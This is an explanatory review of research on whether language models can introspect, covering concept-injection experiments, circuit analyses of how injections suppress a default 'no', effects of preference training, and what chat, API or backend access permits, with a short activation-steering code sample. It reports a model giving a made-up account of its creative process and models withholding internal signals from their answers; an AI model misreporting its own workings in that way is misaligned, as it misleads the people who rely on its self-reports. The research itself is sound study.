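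They found the same weakness in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which asked models to predict how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted it, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. Injecting the vector for "Rome" changed the model's prediction in the expected direction, which looked like evidence of self-monitoring. But a classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" predicted the strength of the original belief better than Gemma 3 27B did, at 57% against 48%. The model could have been estimating the answer from the two names, and the injection would have changed that estimate too.

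Lindsey's experiment does meet the condition. The text is the same with and without an injection, so the model could not work out from the input whether a concept had been injected.

The other condition, second-order computation, is close to Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation. A representation of bread is first-order, and a second-order representation would be about that representation, for instance that it is unusually strong or has no source in the text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel compare this to reflection in programming. Any program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. Every answer a language model gives depends on its activations, so correctly judging a film review's sentiment does not prove that the model has inspected its own sentiment representation.

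No level of accuracy can establish second-order computation. Suppose someone adds a rule that makes a model print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length exceeds 10. The rule would catch the injection in the tennis example, which increased the length from 5.5 to about 13. Its reports would be accurate and would depend causally on the activations, but the rule has no representation of a thought or of anything happening to one. A researcher couldn't distinguish it from a system that really monitored itself by their answers alone.

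### When a prompt creates the obsession

The next best test is a case in which the two explanations predict different answers. In Lindsey's design, the statements "someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that could detect only that its state was unusual would get a perfect score. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel separated the two statements with a third kind of trial, which they call the "gaslight" condition. They injected nothing, but before the usual explanation of the experiment they added an instruction telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it. This text alone could put the model into an unusual state.

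In the first test, the model could answer either that a thought had been injected or that there had been no intervention. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with a fair number of detections and very few false positives on ordinary control trials. Llama did considerably better than Claude had in Lindsey's study. But both models often reported an injected thought on trials with the obsessive prompt.

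One could defend those answers, because the prompt had, in a manner of speaking, put a thought into the model's mind, and no option described this. The researchers therefore added a third option, so that the model could choose between a manipulated prompt, altered activations and no intervention. With three options, Llama's accuracy was close to chance, and it chose "altered activations" disproportionately often. Qwen3 32B mostly answered that there had been no intervention. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, failed with three. The researchers tried more than one wording, and whenever a model passed the two-option test, it failed the three-option test.

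Llama's errors are what we would expect from a model that notices oddness of any kind. Qwen's errors are less informative, because it prefers "no intervention" on every kind of trial and may just be reluctant to report anything. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel acknowledge that some models may favour one option. A model that fails the test could still represent the content of its own state correctly without knowing whether the state came from the prompt or from a researcher, much as a person can be aware of a tune in their head without knowing where they heard it.

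Lederman and Mahowald's experiment with "Bread." suggests that not every oddity in the text leads a model to claim it detects a thought. Without an injection, neither Qwen3 235B nor Llama 3.1 405B made this claim after answering an explanation of an experiment with a single unrelated word. But these models are larger than the ones that failed the three-way test, and one unrelated word is a much weaker manipulation than an instruction to be obsessed. No one has yet reported trying the obsessive prompt on Claude, and only Anthropic can run the matching injections there.

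### A year of results, run again

Shiller's *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December 2026, reviews the first year of this research for Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. It reproduces the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tests how much of the results can be explained without introspection. It also examines how accurate answers relate to models' tendency to deny having mental states. This tendency matters because a model that denies having any thoughts or feelings may answer "no" whatever has happened in its activations.

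Shiller calls the current results "fairly messy" and concludes that other explanations account for much of the appearance of introspection and generally undermine the case for it. He doesn't claim to settle the matter, because the most plausible candidates for introspection are closed models that outsiders can't test directly. But since similar results in open models have other explanations, he argues that it is now up to researchers with access to the closed models to show that theirs are different.

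This conclusion depends partly on how likely one thought introspection was to begin with. Shiller assumes that we shouldn't expect current training methods to produce it by default. On that assumption, an ordinary explanation that covers most of the results is enough to leave the rest in doubt. Someone who thought introspection was a likely by-product of training would need stronger evidence against it, and could point out that no single alternative explanation covers all the results. For example, a push towards "yes" doesn't help a model find one altered sentence among ten, and a detector without access to content can't explain the bits of information reported in *Latent Introspection*.

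The critics concede more than their titles might suggest. Hahami and colleagues call introspection real but partial and dependent on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald tentatively conclude that open models can introspect, in the sense of detecting that something unusual has occurred. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account, in which people often explain their own behaviour with plausible reasons they have made up. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel don't say that the models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach a model to tell an injection from a prompt. They also recognise that Lindsey and others define introspection by what a model can do, which makes the claim weaker than the one Singh and colleagues criticise.

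Lindsey concedes that the experiment doesn't demonstrate metacognitive representation, and *Latent Introspection* found that its model denied the injection by default. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-wrote, reports moderate detection rates with no false positives across varied prompts. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one prompt's wording, but testing more prompts of the same kind can't show how the model arrives at its answer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel want evidence of a second-order process that researchers can separate from the ordinary one inside the model. They cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which studies the circuits behind detection, as a first step towards that evidence.

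## What happens inside a model that detects an injection

A model's answers can't show how it arrived at them, so several groups have looked for the parts of the network that produce a correct report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* looked for them in Gemma 3 27B, using Lindsey's prompt and vectors for 500 concepts. The researchers injected each vector at layer 37 of 62 in 100 trials, and the model claimed to detect a thought in 38% of them on average. It never claimed this in control trials numbered 1 to 10, but when the prompt announced "Trial 30", it reliably claimed to detect apples.

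Detection rates varied widely between concepts. The model detected 55 concepts in at least 90% of trials, including "garlic" (every trial) and "bread" (91%). It never detected 63 others, including "silk", "mirrors" and "irony". The lengths of the vectors explained little of this variation, so the researchers looked for something else that the detected vectors had in common.

### More than a push in one direction

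The detected vectors might simply point partly along a direction that makes the model say "yes". To test this, the researchers separated the 242 concepts that the model detected in at least 32% of trials from the 258 that it detected less often. Subtracting one group's mean vector from the other's gave the direction that separates the groups. They then split each concept vector into the part along this direction and the remainder, and exchanged one part at a time with that of a random concept from the other group. These are the detection rates:

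| Concepts | Vector unchanged | Part along the direction exchanged | Remainder exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Seldom detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The part along the direction and the remainder affected the answer about equally, so the direction alone did not decide it. If it had, exchanging the part along the direction would have reversed the two rates, and exchanging the remainder would have changed nothing.

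In another test, the researchers took pairs of concepts, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the difference and then its exact opposite. The model detected both for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of often-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of seldom-detected ones. If a single direction produced "yes", the model could detect at most one of the two, because reversing a vector that pushed towards "yes" would make it push towards "no".

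The direction that separates the groups still has some influence on detection. The logit lens links one end of it to words such as "facts" and "knowledge" and the other to "confused" and "ambiguous", so the model may find vectors for definite, factual things easier to detect. A prediction from this direction accounted for 31% of the variation in detection rates between concepts, compared with 44% for a linear prediction from the whole vector and 62% for one from features in later layers. This suggests that the later layers do some non-linear processing of the injected vector.

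### How an injection switches off "no"

To locate that processing, the researchers replaced the output of one component at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the small network in layer 45 reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. This network was also the only component whose output clearly raised detection when they copied it from an injected run into an ordinary one. Disabling whole attention layers had little effect.

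They then examined these small networks with transcoders and found that two kinds of feature mattered. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the output of a layer's small network from its input, using only a few features at a time.

Gates are features that promote the answer "no". They are mostly in layers 45 to 61 and are most active when there is no injection. In ordinary text, the most influential gate is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding no". Evidence carriers are features that become more active as an injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and they are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections and informal phrases.

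For bread, the process works like this:

1. The vector enters at layer 37 and activates features related to food, along with others that aren't specific to any concept.
2. These features activate evidence carriers in the next few layers.
3. The carriers suppress the gates from layer 45 onwards.
4. Support for "no" falls, and the model can answer "yes".

A simplified calculation shows how this circuit can detect opposite vectors. Let x be the amount injected along some line. Carrier A has activity x when x is positive, carrier B has activity −x when x is negative, and each is otherwise 0. If the gate's activity is 10 − A − B, it is 10 without an injection and falls to 4 when x is 6 or −6, even though each carrier responds to only one direction. The real gates' activity is also highest at zero and falls on both sides.

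The researchers tested the circuit by injecting concepts while holding about 200 gates at their values from runs without an injection, which lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into ordinary ones made the model claim a detection in up to 25.1% of trials. No small set of evidence carriers had a comparable effect, but holding about 441,000 of them at their ordinary values lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Holding the main gate's carriers at their ordinary values roughly doubled that gate's activity. The 200 features that most directly promoted "yes" had no measurable effect on detection, so the model seems to say "yes" mainly because its default "no" is weaker.

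Naming the injected concept depends on largely different parts of the model than detecting the injection. The researchers measured naming separately by starting the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought. Detection worked best when they injected the concept in the middle layers, but naming kept improving as they injected it closer to the final layer. Holding the gates at their ordinary values reduced the rate of correct names only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Holding the carriers at theirs reduced it to 38.3%, so the carriers also seem to convey some information about which concept was injected. These results support Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between noticing a disturbance and identifying it, though the two processes overlap.

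### A similar division among attention heads

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for a circuit in three smaller models: Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or at none, and asked the model to give the label or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so neither a judge model nor the model's own earlier words could affect the result. Depending on the model, it chose the right label in 44 to 66% of injection trials on average, and "none" in 63 to 89% of control trials. With random vectors of the same length, the models chose the right label less often than chance, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the successes.

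In each model, 32 attention heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported. Zou and colleagues call these gate heads and router heads. To separate their roles, they took a run without an injection and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one token and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' token in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' token in 3 to 5%. But when the gate heads kept their ordinary outputs, giving the router heads information about an injection did not fully restore the reports.

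Zou and colleagues also asked why some concepts are easier to locate than others. The vectors for easier concepts changed the gate heads' keys only 8 to 22% more than the vectors for harder ones, but those changes matched the heads' queries 20 to 80% better. Whether a model reports an injection therefore seems to depend more on how well the change matches these queries than on how large it is.

Both studies found a stage that controls whether the model reports anything, but they found it in different components, possibly because the tasks differ. Zou and colleagues inject at a single token, so attention has to carry the information to the answer, whereas in Lindsey's procedure the injection continues while the model answers. Zou and colleagues also point out that a transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its features may not match the model's own computation exactly.

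The researchers could suppress or produce a report by changing specific parts of the model between the injection and the answer, so the evidence goes beyond the models' answers. It also makes it less likely that the injection simply pushed Gemma towards "yes". But the main gate is active before "no" in many kinds of text, so the circuit alone doesn't explain why an injection would leave a model's other "no" answers unchanged.

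The circuit also doesn't answer the objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model may only be detecting an anomaly. Zou and colleagues think anomaly detection can be introspection. They count noticing an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on that change, arises inside the model, and isn't just a direct translation of the vector into an answer. This part of the dispute is about what counts as introspection, so finding more of the circuit won't resolve it.

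### What preference training adds

The base version of Gemma 3 27B, trained only to predict text, claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials. Its answers therefore did not distinguish injection trials from control trials. The main gate's response to injections was also much weaker in this version. The base model apparently lacked a reliable "no" response for an injection to switch off.

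*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested public checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, copies of the model saved at successive stages of training, to find out when the ability to detect injections appears. The model still couldn't tell injection trials from control trials after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. It could do so only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to train the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

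The researchers then gave the OLMo model several kinds of further training on 5,000 preference pairs. The scores are detection rates minus false-positive rates, in percentage points:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| DPO after supervised fine-tuning | +14.4 |
| DPO directly on the base model | +8.4 |
| DPO with preferences shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| Imitating the preferred answers only | −13.5 |
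| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |

A negative score means the model claimed to detect a thought more often in control trials than in injection trials. Imitating the preferred answers didn't help, so the contrast with the rejected ones seems to matter. The subject of the answers mattered less. Multilingual examples alone gave a score of 14.9, and leaving out all the safety examples still gave 11.5.

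The result depended on how far DPO allowed the model to move from its starting point, and one setting gave no improvement. On the base version of Gemma, the researchers' best attempt reached only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's finished model. They did not find out how preference training produces the circuit. Post-training also seems to limit the ability, because weakening the model's trained denials raised detection considerably, with a modest rise in false positives.

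### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model can carry information about an injection and still answer that there wasn't one. *Latent Introspection* ended the injection before asking Qwen2.5 Coder 32B about it. With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so anyone reading the replies would have concluded that the model detected nothing.

The logit lens, by contrast, showed a difference between injected and ordinary runs. The researchers had injected concepts in layers 21 to 42 of 64, and the difference appeared around layer 48. It was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% in injected runs, and then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. The logit lens is fairly reliable this late in a model, so the drop is unlikely to be the result of poor readings. The suppression could come from post-training,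 from what the model learned in pretraining about how AI systems talk, or from a tendency to answer "no" to unfamiliar questions. The researchers did not test these possibilities. Gates like those in Gemma could also play a part, but no one has looked for them in this model.

The document that raised this probability to 39.9% explained how stored keys and values carry information forward and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Without an injection, the probability rose only to 0.8%. Injecting random noise hardly changed the model's answers, and injecting a concept hardly changed its answers to clear factual questions. But its answers to questions on which it was unsure, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with 39.1 for the question about injection. Under several prompts, these answers shifted more than the answer about injection did,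 so some of the effect may come from general uncertainty.

The informative text also wasn't necessary. The most accurate of 24 prompts asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and included a page of meaningless filler. With that prompt, the model answered correctly 84% of the time, averaged over injected and ordinary runs. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative text lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so a prompt that helps one model detect an injection can make another less accurate.

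*Did I See It or Think It?* tested directly whether a concept was still available when Gemma 3 27B failed to report it. The model saw a blank grey image and had to state what it saw, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was. It correctly reported the concept as a thought in 34.7% of trials with the questions in that order, and in none when the question about injection came first.

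The researchers then took the difference between activations at layer 45 in injection trials where the model leaned towards "yes" and those where it leaned towards "no". They added this difference while the model answered the reordered questions about other concepts. Correct reports rose from zero to 38.7%, so the information had already been present in the model. With a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, the same addition produced more "yes" answers, but only 2.7% of reports were correct, and in about half the trials the model listed the concept as something it saw in the image. With the original order of questions, the addition mainly caused false alarms. A missing report can thus mean that the model withheld the concept or attributed it to the wrong source.

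Rubin and colleagues tested OLMo 3 32B throughout its pretraining and found that a probe could identify the altered sentence in their nine-sentence test from the model's activations long before the model could report it. After 8.4 billion tokens of training text, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model answered the same trials at chance, 11.1%. In the finished base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

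The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because it learned from 288 labelled trials in each round of testing, while the model had no examples. The same probe setting reached 37.2% even before any training, which fits the traces the researchers found in networks with random weights. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can locate an injection without necessarily having wider access to its own computation.

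This base model could locate an injection without preference training, but the base models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* could not tell whether one had occurred. The results are compatible because locating an injection only requires the model to choose a sentence, without deciding between "yes" and "no".

### Training a model to report injections

If the information is already present, a little training might be enough to make a model report it. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models on injections of 500 concepts, then tested them on 121 others. Qwen2.5 32B detected 7.9% of injections before training and 95.5% after, and it named the concept correctly in 71.2% of trials, with no false positives. Gemma 2 9B improved from 0% to 90.8%, but Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%.

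The trained models had not become general anomaly detectors. In Gemma 2 9B, detection depended on how closely a vector's direction matched the vectors produced by the method used in training. Vectors from a linear probe had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with those vectors, and the model detected 91% of them. The model detected only 1% of the vectors from another method, which were just as long but had a cosine similarity of 0.29. It also did not detect random vectors, but this is weaker evidence because training had included them as cases where the right answer was "no".

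Rivera and Africa found that the layers after the injection gradually turned the changes caused by different concepts towards one shared direction. The average cosine between these changes and that direction rose from about 0.2 at layer 28, where they injected, to 0.75 at layer 41, the last layer. They found no small group of attention heads responsible for detection. When they calculated the turned version of a vector and injected it directly at layer 41, the model was as likely to report a detection as in a normal injected run. The original vector had no such effect there. The model turned vectors in a similar way before fine-tuning, so the training seems to have redirected an existing process.

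High scores after training don't show that a model could introspect before it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that fine-tuning may create a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), which also trained small models on such tasks, found the same general shift towards answering "yes" in small models that Hahami and colleagues had found in Llama 3.1 8B.

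*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a simpler form of training, in which the researchers trained a single vector and added it permanently at layer 29 of Gemma 3 27B. On concepts not used in training, the vector raised detection of injections by 75 percentage points without any false positives. Detection also improved for injections in later layers, which the researchers take as a sign that the vector amplifies an ability the model already had.

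But the vector also made the model's answers shorter and more assertive, and it didn't improve other kinds of self-knowledge. When the researchers prefilled words in the model's response, it recognised that it hadn't written them in 16% of cases, down from 36% without the vector. It was also less likely to mention a hint in its reasoning when the hint had changed its answer to a multiple-choice question.

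Learning to detect injections didn't help models resist them. Rivera and Africa injected vectors that favoured wrong answers to factual questions, and all five models gave the intended wrong answer more often after detection training. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase arose because strong injections more often made the untrained models produce garbled text, which didn't count as the intended answer. The training also damaged Gemma's other abilities, lowering its score on school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the fine-tuning at 90% strength kept detection intact but raised the mathematics score only to 33.2%.

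## What full access, an API and a chat window each allow

All the injections and removals described so far required changing a model's activations while it ran. Most people who use language models can't do this because they have only API or chat access. The table shows what each level of access allows at each step of an experiment on the concept of bread.

| Step | Backend access | API access | Chat access |
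|---|---|---|---|
| Find a vector | Record activations for texts with and without bread, then subtract the averages | Not possible, because the API returns no activations | Not possible |
| Add it | Add the vector at a chosen layer, strength and set of tokens | Not possible; the user can only write about bread in the prompt | As with an API |
| Remove it | Project out the direction or exchange it for another | Not possible; the user can only delete words from the prompt | As with an API |
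| Run controls | Random vectors, other concepts, unrelated questions, runs without an injection | Thousands of runs with reworded or unrelated prompts | A few conversations, compared by hand |
| Ask the model | Check its answer against the concept the researcher injected | Measure how often it claims an injection when the user has made none | Read one such answer at a time |

Changing the text can't replace the second and third steps. For example, deleting the word "bread" from a passage about kneading dough doesn't remove the concept, because the model can still infer it from the mention of dough.

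Outsiders can use closed models, including the most capable ones, only through an API or a chat window. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested open-weight models in *Can LLMs Introspect?* partly because they couldn't repeat Lindsey's experiment on the Claude model he used.

### Why typing "think about bread" is not an injection

If a chat user types "Think about bread" before a question about tennis, the model may well mention bread in its answer. Wu and colleagues found prompting better than any vector at making a model write about a concept. But the model can read the instruction, so if it then reports a thought about bread, it may only be repeating the prompt. An injection leaves the text unchanged, so the model can't have copied the concept from there.

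The instruction also changes the activation along many directions at once. The activation from the tennis passage was (2, 5, 1), with 2 units of bread, 5 of tennis and 1 of food. Suppose that typing the instruction first changes it to (4, 3, 3). The amount of bread is then 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, an increase of 2.8, but tennis has fallen by 2 and food has risen by 2. Injecting 2.8 units of bread would instead give (3.68, 5, 3.24), so tennis would stay at 5. Food would still rise because the bread and food directions overlap, but the researcher can calculate by how much.

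In a real model, the instruction also adds tokens, and every later token can use their keys and values at every layer. The instruction may change how strongly the activations represent bread, but also how strongly they represent "this is a request" or "the user is testing me". Someone without backend access can't measure these changes. If the answer changes, they learn that the text had an effect, but not which direction in the activations produced it.

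Prompting and injection are related because a concept vector begins as the effect of a prompt. But separating a concept such as bread from the prompt's other effects means subtracting activations, which requires backend access.

Prompts are also useful as a comparison with injections. Telling open models that they were obsessed with a concept made them report an injected thought. That instruction can be typed into any chat window, but the matching injections need backend access.

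### What a chat user learns by asking

Suppose a chat user asks a model whether it detects an injected thought, and it reports one about the sea. The user has injected nothing, so this is a control trial and the answer is probably a false positive. The company running the model could in principle be steering it, but the user has no record of the activations to check. If the model answers "no", it is probably right, but this doesn't show that it can detect injected thoughts, because a model that always answers "no" would be right too.

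A "yes" is weak evidence of an injection here, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose one conversation in a million contains an injection, and the model detects 20% of injections but raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary conversations. A million conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.2 correct detections, so only about one "yes" in 50,000 would be correct. If a researcher instead injected a concept in half the trials, about 95% of the same model's "yes" answers would be correct.

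A detailed answer isn't necessarily more reliable. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description listed six steps, and the "Revision" step included the claim to have "read the poem aloud several times", which the model had no way to do. Comșa and Shanahan allow that other parts of the description could loosely match something in the model; "thinking about" elephants, for example, might correspond to activity in features for elephants. But they consider it much more likely that the model was imitating how human writers describe their work.

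Such conversations can still provide some evidence. An impossible claim like this one shows that at least part of a report is false. A user can also ask the same question in many new conversations to estimate the false-positive rate and find out how it depends on the wording. Gemma 3 27B's tendency to report apples when the prompt announces "Trial 30" appeared in control trials, so someone with only a chat window could have discovered it. The answers also show what a model has learned to say about itself. If it routinely denies having inner states, that helps researchers interpret its "no" in an injection experiment.

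The model behind a chat window changes over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records updates in June, August and October to the model used in ChatGPT, so a user who repeats a question months later may be testing a different model.

### What an API adds

With an API, a user can run the same question thousands of times with exact control over the prompt. Some APIs also return the probability of each likely next token, which can reveal effects too small to notice in the replies.

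The vgel.me experiments show how much difference this can make. Injecting bread raised the probability of "yes" to the detection question from 0.150% to 0.193%, and the author needed only one run of each kind to see it. Someone who could read only the replies would have to count how often "yes" appeared. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly:

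n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For "bread", this comes to about 145,000 runs with the injection and as many without. For "cat", which raised the probability to 0.522%, it comes to about 3,800 of each. The same calculation applies to an API user who compares two prompts.

Several leading closed models no longer return these probabilities. Google introduced them for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum why newer models didn't return them, and the reply was that this was intended for all 3.X models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the probabilities as "always empty".

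OpenAI still offers token probabilities for some models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers not to request them when a model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason before answering, but developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra.

Reasoning also makes self-reports harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5.2 always has its reasoning mode on and adjusts how much it reasons before each reply. A self-report may therefore be based on text the model has just written in its reasoning, and Lindsey's criterion of internality excludes such reports. A user who sees only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, can't rule this out.

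Prefills have also become less widely available. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended them to developers, but according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both models now return an error when given a prefill. An API user therefore can't start Fable 5.2's answer with a claim to have detected a thought and see which word the model supplies when nobody has injected a concept. This would be a useful control because a word the model tends to supply anyway could otherwise be mistaken for a detection.

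A user might also try the part of Lindsey's third experiment that needs no injection, by inserting "bread" as an earlier reply and asking the model whether it meant to say that. Fable 5.2 rejects a request that includes the model's record of its reasoning if the user has altered earlier messages. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes such restrictions as protection against distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. The error message suggests removing the record, so it seems the user can still alter the conversation, but the model then has to continue without its earlier reasoning.

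An API sometimes lets users control a setting and then ask the model about it. Comșa and Shanahan used temperature, which determines how randomly a model chooses its words. They set it to 0.5 or 1.5 in Gemini 1.0 Pro and asked the model whether it was high or low. At 0.5, the model correctly answered that it was low, because its recent responses had been consistent and unadventurous. At 1.5, with the same prompt, it denied in eccentric English having such a setting. Comșa and Shanahan count correct answers of this kind as a minimal form of introspection, because the setting causes the report.

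The temperature affects a model's report of it only through the text the model has written, so another reader could make the same inference. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites a stricter standard from Song and colleagues, who require a self-report to be more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with the same amount of computation or less. An API user can apply a version of this test by giving the text to a second model and asking it to guess the temperature. But OpenAI doesn't allow custom temperatures for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic tells developers to leave the setting out for Fable 5.2.

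Where a provider offers fine-tuning, researchers can also use it to know something about a model in advance. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a study in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to classify examples using a randomly chosen weight for each feature. The models then reported those weights accurately. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been recalling stored knowledge about themselves instead of monitoring what they were doing at the time.

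### Ways to get backend access

The most direct way to get full access is to download an open-weight model and run it. Memory is usually the main obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB and Gemma 3 27B takes up 54 GB, not counting the stored keys and values. Storing the parameters less precisely saves memory but loses some accuracy.

Most such models run in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. PyTorch lets users attach a hook to a layer, which is a small function that runs each time the layer finishes and can replace its output. In simplified form, injection and removal look like this:

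```python
def inject(layer, inputs, output):
    return output + strength * bread

def remove(layer, inputs, output):
    amount = (output * unit).sum(-1, keepdim=True)
    return output - amount * unit

hook = model.layers[40].register_forward_hook(inject)
# run the model here
hook.remove()
```

Here `bread` is the concept vector and `unit` is the same vector rescaled to length 1. The last line ends the injection. To remove the concept instead, the researcher attaches `remove` in place of `inject`.

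The vgel.me post describes a complete experiment of this kind on Qwen2.5 Coder 32B. To make a bread vector, the author compared activations for "Please talk about bread" and "Please talk about anything", each followed by the same short pieces of text. The code then ran two copies of the conversation, each with its own stored keys and values, and injected the vector into one copy during the first exchange only. The other copy was the control.

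When the prompt included an explanation of how introspection might work, the bread injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 20.2%, multiplying the odds by about 33. On unrelated questions whose answer was no, the probability rose from 0.001% to 0.003%, only about tripling the odds. A general push towards "yes" therefore seems too small to explain the result. But the unrelated questions were limited to those where the model gave "no" a very high probability, and in *Latent Introspection* the same model's answers shifted much more when the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were closer.

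Researchers can sometimes use vectors that others have already found. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a free collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to the 27B version.

People without suitable hardware can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a remote service that runs open models on shared computers and lets users read and change the models' activations. Users write experiments with NNsight, a Python package that also works with models on their own machines. NNsight turns the experiment into a list of operations, which the server carries out while the model runs. This avoids sending large amounts of data back and forth. For Gemma 3 27B, the activations of a single layer for a million tokens take up about 11 GB at two bytes per number. Registration is free, and the hosted models have included several sizes of Llama 3.1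 and versions of DeepSeek-R1.

Some websites require no programming. On Neuronpedia, visitors can steer a hosted model with an autoencoder feature or their own vector, and choose the strength, temperature and random seed. The seed fixes the random choices, so visitors can compare two runs that differ only in the steering. They should also be able to use a random vector as a control. A Neuronpedia demonstration made with Anthropic lets visitors use their own conversations to compare an ordinary Llama 70B with a version that limits harmful replies by capping its activations.

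A visitor to such a site can ask a steered model whether it detects an injected thought, and will know the right answer. But if the steering continues while the model answers, naming the concept correctly is only weak evidence that the model detected it.

Hosted tools can also disappear. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a public steering page for Llama 3 8B, but the company has since retired the page and its API. A researcher who has downloaded the model can still repeat an old experiment.

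Companies could offer similar access to closed models without releasing their parameters. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* makes recommendations for such a "research API", based on a review of earlier studies and interviews with researchers. It found that a lack of access often limits research, though the access needed varies greatly between fields. For injection and removal, being able to read and add to the residual stream at one layer might be enough. The company would have to run researchers' changes without slowing down other users' requests or exposing the model's parameters.

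### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

In May 2024, anyone could talk to a closed model while its developer was steering it. Anthropic had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) announced a version of the model with this feature turned up, and that version stayed online for 24 hours. When a user asked how to spend $10, the reply recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. A request for a love story produced one about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024) asked for pet pelican names in *Golden Gate Claude*, and the first one on the list was "Golden Gate".

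Visitors could see the effect of steering, but they couldn't choose another feature, change the strength or try a random direction of the same length. At most, they could put the same questions to an ordinary Claude model for comparison. Anthropic said it had neither told the model to pretend to be a bridge nor fine-tuned it. Visitors couldn't verify this from their conversations, because hidden instructions could have produced similar ones.

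Chat users, unusually, knew something about the model's activations, so they could have asked whether it detected a change and checked the answer. But naming the bridge would not have shown that the model had detected the change, because it mentioned the bridge in reply to most questions.

### One claim, tested at each level

Suppose a model completes "The main ingredient of the food sold in loaves is" with "flour". The claim is that it first identifies the food as bread and then recalls what bread is made of, but it may instead have learned a direct association between loaves and flour.

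In a chat window, the user could ask the model how it reached the answer. It would probably mention bread, but it could give that explanation however it had reached the answer. A better test is to change one of the facts. The user tells a story in which people make bread from chestnuts, then asks for the main ingredient of the food sold in loaves there. If the model answers "chestnuts", it has connected loaves with bread. As a control, the user tells another story in which people make cheese from chestnuts and asks the same question. The answer should still be "flour".

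A user with API access can repeat this test with 200 different questions, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of words. Running three versions of each question (with no story, the relevant story and the control story) five times each takes 3,000 requests. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. If each request used 100 input tokens and 200 output tokens, including any reasoning, the test would cost about $26. However, the story's mention of bread may prompt the model to take a step that it skips when it reads the original sentence. A model that reasons in writing may also take this step in its text instead of in its activations.

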